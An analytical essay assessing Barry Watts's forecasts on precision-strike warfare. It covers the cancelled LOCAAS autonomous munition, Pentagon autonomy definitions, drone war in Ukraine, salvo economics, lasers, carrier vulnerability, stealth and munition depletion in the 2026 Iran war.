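American policy now makes the same distinction. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) calls a weapon autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose its own targets and attack them with no more input from a person. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not.

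| Weapon | Who selects the target | Category under the 2023 definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Laser-guided bomb | Aircrew | None, because the directive excludes munitions that an operator guides manually |
| Sidewinder | Pilot, before launch | Semi-autonomous |
| LOCAAS, if an operator must approve each target | Operator, during flight | Semi-autonomous |
| LOCAAS, if an operator can only stop an attack | Software | Autonomous, operator-supervised |
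| LOCAAS with no data link | Software | Autonomous |

A weapon with a data link is semi-autonomous only if it waits for permission to attack, rather than attacking unless someone stops it.

### Why the services gave it up

LOCAAS is a useful test of the explanations Watts had drawn from bombs, torpedoes and tanks. If elusive targets lead forces to adopt guided weapons, the Air Force should have strongly wanted LOCAAS, because mobile launchers are elusive and no unguided weapon can reliably destroy them. It did for a time. Aviation Week's *LOCAAS named top priority, plans data link demo* describes LOCAAS as the service's top armament development priority, but adds that its future might depend on putting a person in the loop. By 2007 Watts expected the Air Force to let the program end, and Military Periscope's *Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS)* confirms that it was cancelled.

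Watts blamed the "cultural reluctance" of senior officers to accept a truly autonomous weapon. His main evidence was that the Air Force insisted on adding a data link after the powered programme began in 1998, although the programme was meant to demonstrate a munition that could work alone. With a laser-guided bomb, a crew can switch off the laser and spoil the attack in the last seconds. Officers wanted similar control over LOCAAS because, Watts thought, they feared a robot "running amok".

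The link is weaker evidence about culture than it seems, because it also made the munition more useful. In a test described by Aerospace News, the operator redirected LOCAAS towards a moving vehicle that other sensors were tracking, and LOCAAS sent back the positions of vehicles it had found. If the lack of human control had been the only obstacle, the link should have removed it, but the Air Force still gave up the programme. Watts could reply that the link defeated the munition's purpose, since a munition that waits for an operator once more depends on a signal that an enemy can jam. That is possible, but officers could then also have rejected the compromise on practical grounds, which makes the cancellation poor evidence about culture.

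Watts's other example was the Army's Loitering Attack Missile, a similar weapon meant to launch from a container of missiles on the ground. He suspected that the same fears had led the Army to drop it, but admitted that cost may have contributed. An Army budget document of February 2006 recorded concerns about its cost. The container's other missile, the Precision Attack Missile, was meant to attack targets that people had chosen. The Army cancelled that missile too, in 2010, after poor test results and a steep rise in its price, so discomfort with autonomy can't have been the project's only problem.

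Money and demand explain much of the rest. In 2006 American forces were fighting insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan, where few targets resembled the vehicles in the LOCAAS catalogue. They also had armed drones, whose crews could search for hours and decide for themselves what to attack. Drones were a poor alternative against strong air defences, but they suited these wars. RAND researchers who studied the Air Force's future missions for the Pentagon's 2006 defence review suggested that the service might do well to have fewer "shooters" and many more "finders".

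The remaining reluctance was well founded. A shape-matching system can recognise a launcher without detecting the school next to it, or a Soviet-built tank without identifying which side owns it. Coalition aircraft patrolling Iraq's no-fly zones before 2003 had sometimes dropped laser-guided bombs filled with concrete to hit air-defence weapons placed beside mosques and schools. Commanders must still distinguish military targets from civilians and weigh the expected harm, even when software chooses the moment of attack. If LOCAAS had struck a bus, investigators would have had to divide responsibility among the officer who chose the search area, the engineers who compiled the catalogue and the officials who approved the weapon.

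The services do not seem to have objected to onboard recognition itself. In 2003 an American bomber dropped Skeet, the infrared submunition from Assault Breaker, on an Iraqi armoured column. The crew had a particular column to attack, whereas LOCAAS would have looked for targets that nobody had yet seen. Watts was probably right that officers were uneasy about LOCAAS, but he was too quick to call their unease cultural when the false-target rate was still uncertain.

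### Autonomous weapons in 2026

Watts thought it inevitable that armed forces would eventually field autonomous weapons, and wondered whether China would share the American inhibitions about them. The clearest evidence so far comes from Ukraine, where CSIS reports that automatic target recognition and navigation assistance are routine. Drones carry out about 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides, and most depend on a radio link that jamming or terrain can cut. On some drones, an operator picks a target, and the software then tracks it and steers the drone through the last part of the flight. Because a person still chooses the target, these drones are closer to the Sidewinder than to LOCAAS, which was meant to find its own.

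Russia's V2U drone may already select its own targets. CSIS describes it as fully autonomous and says Russia is already fielding such systems, but concludes in the same analysis that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy. Both statements can be true if the V2U selects its own targets but still needs people for other parts of the mission. Most strikes still take a lot of people. CSIS counts three to six for a typical attack by a single first-person-view drone, which a pilot flies through its camera. Drones have gained recognition software more because of jamming than because of any change in military culture, which supports Watts's technical argument better than his cultural one.

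The Pentagon permits autonomous weapons, but under the 2023 directive three senior officials must approve most of them before formal development and again before fielding. Lawyers must also review them. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in an urgent case. Supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks do not need the senior review, provided they engage only objects such as incoming missiles. All autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not require a person to approve each shot.

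Under the rules, the reluctance that Watts described could continue. Some Pentagon leaders treated the original 2012 directive as a de facto barrier to autonomous weapons, according to Lawfare. Outsiders cannot easily tell how often the review now stops a weapon, because officials would not discuss particular cases for DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Human Rights Watch (2023), by contrast, objects that an internal review does not adequately address the legal and ethical risks or the problem of accountability.

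On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to include the network software that assigns targets. That would close a gap, because a battle network can choose a target and send an ordinary guided munition to hit it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues instead for tightening the existing categories, which officials and commentators often confuse. Congress may also write some of the policy into law. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a draft defence bill that would require commanders to keep "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force. But NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the bill does not specify what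 human judgment involves.

The Pentagon is creating an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the services' drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a memo of 30 November set 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating. A new unified command requires legislation, but according to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act. Its approved mission is to build affordable unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers. Remotely piloted drones would satisfy that mission, so the command's name is not evidence that the services have accepted weapons like LOCAAS.

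In November 2026, governments at United Nations talks in Geneva agreed to hold more talks on autonomous weapons but made no firm commitment to restrict them. According to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), opposition from the United States and Russia weakened the agreement, which left open whether any future measures would be legally binding. The Congressional Research Service (2026) found that international forums had no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, so negotiators must also decide which weapons any rules would cover.

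## The forecast of wars in which both sides have precision strike

Watts uses the term "mature precision-strike regime" for a war in which capable opponents on both sides have guided munitions and battle networks and have adapted to them. American forces had not yet fought such a war. Their campaigns from 1991 to 2003 could not show what it would be like, because none of the enemies could strike back in kind. American forces had never needed to scatter their bases, keep their ships at a distance or manage without satellites. In the 2010 contract study, CSBA compared these campaigns to Germany's invasion of Poland in 1939, an easy victory over an army that had not mastered the new methods.

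The forecasts therefore rest on historical comparisons and war games. In a 2002 game, Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the forces that Iran was expected to have by 2007. His opening surprise attack sank sixteen American ships in the Persian Gulf. The result is a warning, but a game's outcome depends on what its designers assume about each side's weapons.

### How long the American lead would last

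In 2007 Watts thought only the United States would be able to afford a reconnaissance-strike complex for "perhaps another decade or two". Striking anywhere in the world at short notice required navigation and reconnaissance satellites, stealth bombers and radar aircraft. Weaker opponents could seek nuclear weapons or turn to ambushes and terrorism. He expected China to concentrate on anti-access/area-denial, which means using sensors, missiles and other weapons to keep an opponent out of a region or make operating there too dangerous.

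By the end of 2010, the emphasis had shifted to how the American lead in precision strike would end. CSBA pointed to Hezbollah, which fired about 4,000 rockets into Israel in the summer of 2006. Nearly all were unguided, so Hezbollah mostly had to aim at whole cities. If the rockets had had a CEP of 30 to 50 metres, it could have aimed at particular buildings. CSBA's best guess was that the American services would have to adapt by about 2025 to 2030. In *Weapons*, Mahnken (2011) also described the spread of precision weapons to other countries and armed groups, and expected the American advantage to shrink.

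In 2013 Watts asked why other countries had taken so long to catch up. Few had needed to. Russia had the technical ability but little money, and its wars in Chechnya and Georgia did not require long-range precision strike. Britain and France could have built such forces but would not pay for them. Catching up was also very difficult. A missile can hit a port without a sophisticated network, but hitting a moving launcher requires a network that can find the launcher and direct a weapon to it within minutes.

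Watts classified precision strikes as long-range or short-range by whether they need a battle network, not by how far the weapon flies. A Reaper drone's attack in Pakistan counts as long-range because its crew in Nevada depends on satellites, even though its missile travels only a short distance. The F-117 strike on a Baghdad telephone exchange in 1991 counts as short-range because planners already knew where the building was.

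Watts expected short-range guided rockets, artillery, mortars and missiles to spread quickly because many countries made them and would sell them to anyone who could pay. The guidance kit for artillery shells was meant to cost less than $3,000, and Russia, China and Europe were building alternatives to the American navigation satellites.

The distinction corrects a weakness in the 2007 forecast, which measured the American lead by the ability to strike anywhere on earth. A country fighting near its own borders needs much less reach. Russia and Ukraine now attack each other with guided weapons and networked sensors, although neither can conduct such attacks globally, as the United States can.

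### Salvos and their cost

Watts argued in 2007 that guided weapons favour the attacker. One or two hits will usually destroy a target, so the defender must stop almost every incoming weapon, as with nuclear weapons. The attacker only has to fire enough at once for one or two to get through.

Suppose a defence stops each weapon with a probability of 0.8, independently of the others. The chance that it stops all ten weapons in a salvo is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, so there is about an 89 per cent chance that at least one gets through. If the defence stops each weapon with a probability of 0.95, the chance that at least one of the ten gets through falls to about 40 per cent, and the attacker needs to fire 45 for a 90 per cent chance.

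The assumption of independence also matters. Ten missiles of one type face the same jammers and radars, so they tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose the defence stops 98 per cent of weapons on a good day and 62 per cent on a bad one, and the two are equally likely. The average is still 80 per cent, but the chance that at least one of ten missiles gets through falls to about 59 per cent. A shortage of interceptors raises that chance, because a defender who has 16 and fires two at each incoming missile has none left for the ninth.

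Cost limits the attacker too. In 2013 Watts gave average costs, including development, of $26,641 for a satellite-guided JDAM bomb and $1,448,277 for a Tactical Tomahawk cruise missile. He therefore thought an attacker could afford large salvos at short range, but much less easily at the Tomahawk's range of about 900 nautical miles. The comparison understates the cost of using the bomb, since it leaves out the aircraft that must carry it close to the target.

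Even cheap weapons can run short. Nine weeks into the Afghan campaign of 2001, American forces had used about half of their roughly 10,000 JDAM kits. The manufacturer was able to raise output from 750 kits a month to 2,000 by October 2002 because its production line was open.

Expensive missiles are harder to replace, as the American war with Iran in 2026 showed. Ioanes (2026), in *Is the US running out of Tomahawk missiles?*, reported that the United States had purportedly fired at least 850 Tomahawks in just over a month. John (2026), in *America's missile stockpiles will take years to rebuild after Iran*, reported that the Navy had bought an average of 86 a year for a decade and eventually fired more than 1,000. That is over eleven years of purchases at that rate. According to CBS News' *Rapid pace of interceptor and precision-guided weapons use worries Trump administration*, American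 industry could not replace the munitions quickly.

The defenders' stocks fell as well. Oliverio (2026), citing an analysis by the Congressional Budget Office, reports that the Iran war has cost $38 billion and depleted two-thirds of US missile interceptors. The depletion on both sides supports Watts's point about the burden on defenders and his warning that attackers can't afford unlimited long-range salvos. To judge which side the weapons favoured, one would also need to know how many missiles got through and what they hit.

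### Lasers

Watts thought that lasers might eventually shift the advantage to the defender. A laser beam reaches its target almost instantly, so the target has no time to dodge and the weapon needs no guidance after firing. Lasers would make aimed fire effective again at distances where shells and bullets are too slow. He expected each shot to cost no more than a tenth as much as one of the Navy's interceptor missiles.

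His main example in 2007 was the Tactical High-Energy Laser, an American-Israeli project. In tests in New Mexico it heated artillery shells, mortar rounds and rockets until their warheads exploded, and it destroyed rockets in salvos of up to three. A mobile version could have fired about a dozen shots before refuelling, and cloud or smoke could block the beam. Lasers that run on electricity don't need this fuel, but they produce heat that is hard to remove.

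A salvo can still overwhelm a laser that is cheap to fire. If the laser needs three seconds to destroy each missile and ten arrive within twelve seconds, it can stop only four. The defender needs several lasers, or interceptors for the other six.

In May 2025 Israel's defence ministry announced that its air force had shot down enemy drones with prototype lasers. Small drones are much easier targets than ballistic missiles, because they are slower and not built to withstand the heat of re-entry. The heavy use of American interceptors in 2026 suggests that lasers had not yet much reduced the need for them. Watts's claim that lasers could reverse the attacker's advantage remains untested.

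### Satellites and networks

In 2011 Watts made five forecasts for 2040–2050, so recent wars can only show whether events are moving in the direction he expected. One forecast is that dependence on space and cyberspace may become a major American weakness. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, nearly 44 per cent of the guided munitions used in the air campaign relied on satellite-aided guidance. Commercial satellites carried over three-quarters of the air operations centre's satellite communications. Iraq could do little to interfere, but in January 2007 China destroyed one of its own weather satellites with a missile. According to Watts, Chinese theorists consider attacking the opponent's battle network the most important mission in a high-technology war.

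The war in Ukraine partly supports the forecast. Russian jamming has made satellite guidance unreliable in places but has not shut down the American space network. The *Washington Post* reported in 2024 that jamming had reduced the hit rate of American Excalibur artillery shells, which steer by satellite navigation, to less than 10 per cent. Jamming is cheaper than shooting down satellites and easier to repeat. Munitions that find their own targets would reduce the dependence on satellite navigation, though the services had rejected LOCAAS, one such munition.

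### Surface ships

Watts also forecast that aircraft carriers and other surface ships might not survive within reach of an opponent's missiles and sensors. The idea goes back to the Cold War, when each Soviet Oscar-class submarine carried 24 supersonic missiles to overwhelm a carrier group's defences from up to 500 kilometres away. China took up the problem of attacking carriers after American ones sailed towards Taiwan during the 1995–96 crisis. Its best-known weapon for this purpose is the DF-21D, a ballistic missile meant to hit a moving ship.

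Watts explained why it is difficult to hit a moving carrier with a long-range missile. The missile takes about ten minutes to fly 1,000 nautical miles, during which a carrier at 30 knots can travel five nautical miles in any direction. The carrier could therefore be anywhere in an area of π × 5², or about 79 square nautical miles. China's long-range radars can detect a carrier but can't fix its position accurately enough, so satellites must update the missile until its own sensor finds the ship. The defender can make the missile miss by jamming the satellites or deceiving the sensor, without shooting it down.

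China has since built many more missiles. Watts cited a 2012 Pentagon estimate of 75 to 100 DF-21s. In its 2024 report on China, the Pentagon estimated that the country had more than 1,000 medium-range ballistic missiles of all types. Most of these could be fired at airfields instead of ships, so the total doesn't measure the threat to carriers.

The evidence from combat is mixed. Ukrainian cruise missiles sank the Russian cruiser *Moskva* in April 2022. In the Red Sea in 2024, the Houthis of Yemen fired missiles and drones at American warships without sinking any, though they did sink merchant ships. These cases partly support the forecast for surface ships in general, but it is untested for a carrier group facing China. The *Moskva* was poorly protected by American standards, and the Houthis had far fewer weapons and sensors than China. In *Maritime Competition in a Mature Precision-Strike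 Regime*, Krepinevich expects long-range sensors and missiles to shrink oceans to "Mediterranean size", leaving fleets as little room to manoeuvre as they had in that sea in the Second World War.

### Hiders, finders and stealth

In 1996 the defence analyst Michael Vickers described a "hider-finder" competition between gathering information about enemy forces and keeping information from them. He thought the balance between the two might decide how regional wars would be fought up to 2025. Armies hide by moving, using camouflage or digging in. By 2010 China had reportedly built about 5,000 kilometres of tunnels for its missile forces.

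Watts forecast that better sensors might erode the advantage of stealth aircraft. CSBA set out the reasoning in 2010. Long-wavelength radars are better suited to detecting stealth aircraft, but they have historically measured direction and distance too coarsely to guide a missile. Digital versions with electronically steered beams could be more precise. Other systems transmit nothing and instead detect television, telephone and radar signals reflecting off the aircraft. They need enormous computing power to separate the faint reflections from noise, but computing power was doubling every two years. If the trend continued, surface-to-air missiles might "almost always win" against aircraft entering defended airspace.

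The counterargument to doubts about stealth was that Pentagon leaders with access to classified data still planned to buy 2,443 F-35 stealth fighters. The purchase would raise stealth aircraft from about 5.5 per cent of the American combat fleet to around 70 per cent by 2035. But the decision was not independent evidence that stealth would last, since officials also had money and reputations invested in the programme.

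In June 2025 seven American B-2 stealth bombers struck Iranian nuclear sites, and American commanders knew of no shots fired at them. This is evidence that stealth has not become generally ineffective. But Israel had already spent more than a week attacking Iran's air defences. The forecast concerns the best modern radars working as part of an intact network, and it has not yet been tested against such defences.

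### Ground forces and bases

The expectation that massed ground forces, ports and bases would become highly vulnerable has better support. CSBA compared the problem to the one the US Army faced in the 1950s, when it spread out its divisions to limit how much one nuclear weapon could destroy. If conventional guided weapons approached the effect of small nuclear ones, armies would have to disperse again.

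Whether armies should disperse and give up heavy armour depended on how well the enemy could see them. In the 1990s Admiral William Owens, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought that by about 2015 American commanders might have near-perfect information about an area 200 nautical miles square. If he was right, heavy armour would be too easy to find. CSBA rejected that assumption after the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, where deception, cities and mountains had kept commanders far from a complete view of the battlefield. It concluded that armies should disperse but keep heavy armour.

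The war in Ukraine supports the warning about massed forces. *Precision Weapons Revolutionize Russia's War in Ukraine*, published by CEPA, a Washington policy institute, describes constant surveillance, cheap autonomous systems and accurate weapons working together. It attributes Russia's early loss of armoured vehicles near Kyiv partly to a failure to combine arms, and not only to anti-tank missiles. Small drones have since become central to both sides' attacks. Watts had expected guided artillery, rockets and mortars to carry out much of this attack role and did not foresee how important cheap drones would become.

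Events also support the forecast that bases would be in danger. In 2010 CSBA noted a Russian cruise missile that could be hidden in a shipping container. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine used a similar idea against Russia, launching more than a hundred small drones from lorries near air bases and destroying or damaging long-range bombers. The aircraft were in known positions, and Watts thought an attacker needed no sophisticated network to hit such targets. A base with shelters and good local defences would be harder to damage.

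### Power projection

Watts's last forecast is that sending large conventional forces overseas may become too difficult and costly. American forces depend on ports, airfields and large stores of supplies near the war. In the 1991 Gulf War, ships carried more than three-quarters of the roughly 3.15 million short tons moved to the region. An opponent with accurate missiles could attack such shipments as they arrived.

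Moving farther away creates a different problem, because American fighters have limited range. In 2013 Watts noted that none could fly out 1,000 nautical miles and back without refuelling, and that most F-16s and F/A-18s could barely manage 600. China wanted to push American forces 1,000 to 1,500 nautical miles away. At that distance aircraft spend more time travelling and deliver fewer cheap bombs each day, so commanders must rely more on expensive missiles. American planners expected to destroy the enemy's long-range weapons early and then move forward to nearby bases. Watts thought this might work, but found it at least as plausible that the United States would need new ways of fighting.

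The war with Iran partly supports Watts's forecast. The United States could still use great force in the Gulf, but at a high cost. EconoTimes' *U.S. Iran Campaign Estimate Hits $33.4 Billion as Munitions Stocks Tighten* (2026) attributes the $33.4 billion estimate, which covers costs up to 29 June, to the lead inspector general. Munitions accounted for $22.3 billion, about two-thirds of the total. According to CBS News' *U.S. has used nearly all its stockpile of long-range missiles*, unnamed sources said that little of the stockpile remained. That claim probably does not cover Tomahawks, since the Navy had planned to buy nearly 5,000 of the current version. A war with China would probably use up weapons faster, but how much faster is unknown.

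### Attackers' advantage or stalemate

Watts's claim that the offence has the advantage concerns strikes on particular targets. A weapon with this advantage can still make conquest harder, because a defending country can use it to destroy an invader's port. When Watts considered whole campaigns in 2013, he expected "no-go" zones that might be deadlier to enter than the trenches of the First World War.

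The analyst John Stillion offered a historical comparison, which CSBA used in 2010. Railways, the telegraph and modern artillery helped Prussia win quickly in 1870 because its opponents had not mastered industrial war. By 1914 both sides had mastered it, and they fought a four-year war of attrition on the Western Front. The comparison depends on neither side being able to destroy the other's sensors and targeting network. If one side can, it may win quickly.

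In *The Future of Precision-Strike Warfare*, Maurer (2023) develops the case for stalemate, expecting great powers to fight long wars in which each destroys the other's ability to project power while both try to avoid nuclear escalation. This forecast fits Watts's no-go zones better than his general claim about offensive advantage. The American missile shortage of 2026 is consistent with Maurer's view but does not test it, because only one side in that war was a great power.

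Stephen Biddle, who had disputed the lessons of Afghanistan, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2023 that new technology had changed the war in Ukraine less than many people thought, because soldiers adapted by dispersing, digging in and using cover. In his view, whether attacks succeeded still depended heavily on how each side used its forces. Ukraine broke through thin Russian defences near Kharkiv in September 2022 but made little progress against deep, prepared ones the following summer.

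The Kharkiv offensive is strong evidence against the view that precision weapons alone cause stalemate, since both sides had them and the front still moved quickly. It is weaker evidence about the years after 2023, when drones became far more numerous and made it much harder to gather troops for an attack. Biddle's explanation fits the first part of the war well, and Maurer's may fit the later part better. Deciding between them would require evidence from a well-prepared attack on a thin defence under dense drone surveillance.

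Watts was also less confident than Maurer that a stalemate would stay conventional. If no-go zones kept American forces at a distance, leaders might have to choose between staying out of a region and striking the opponent's homeland. Russian doctrine, as he described it in 2013, already allowed for a few low-yield nuclear strikes to end a conventional war that Russia was losing.
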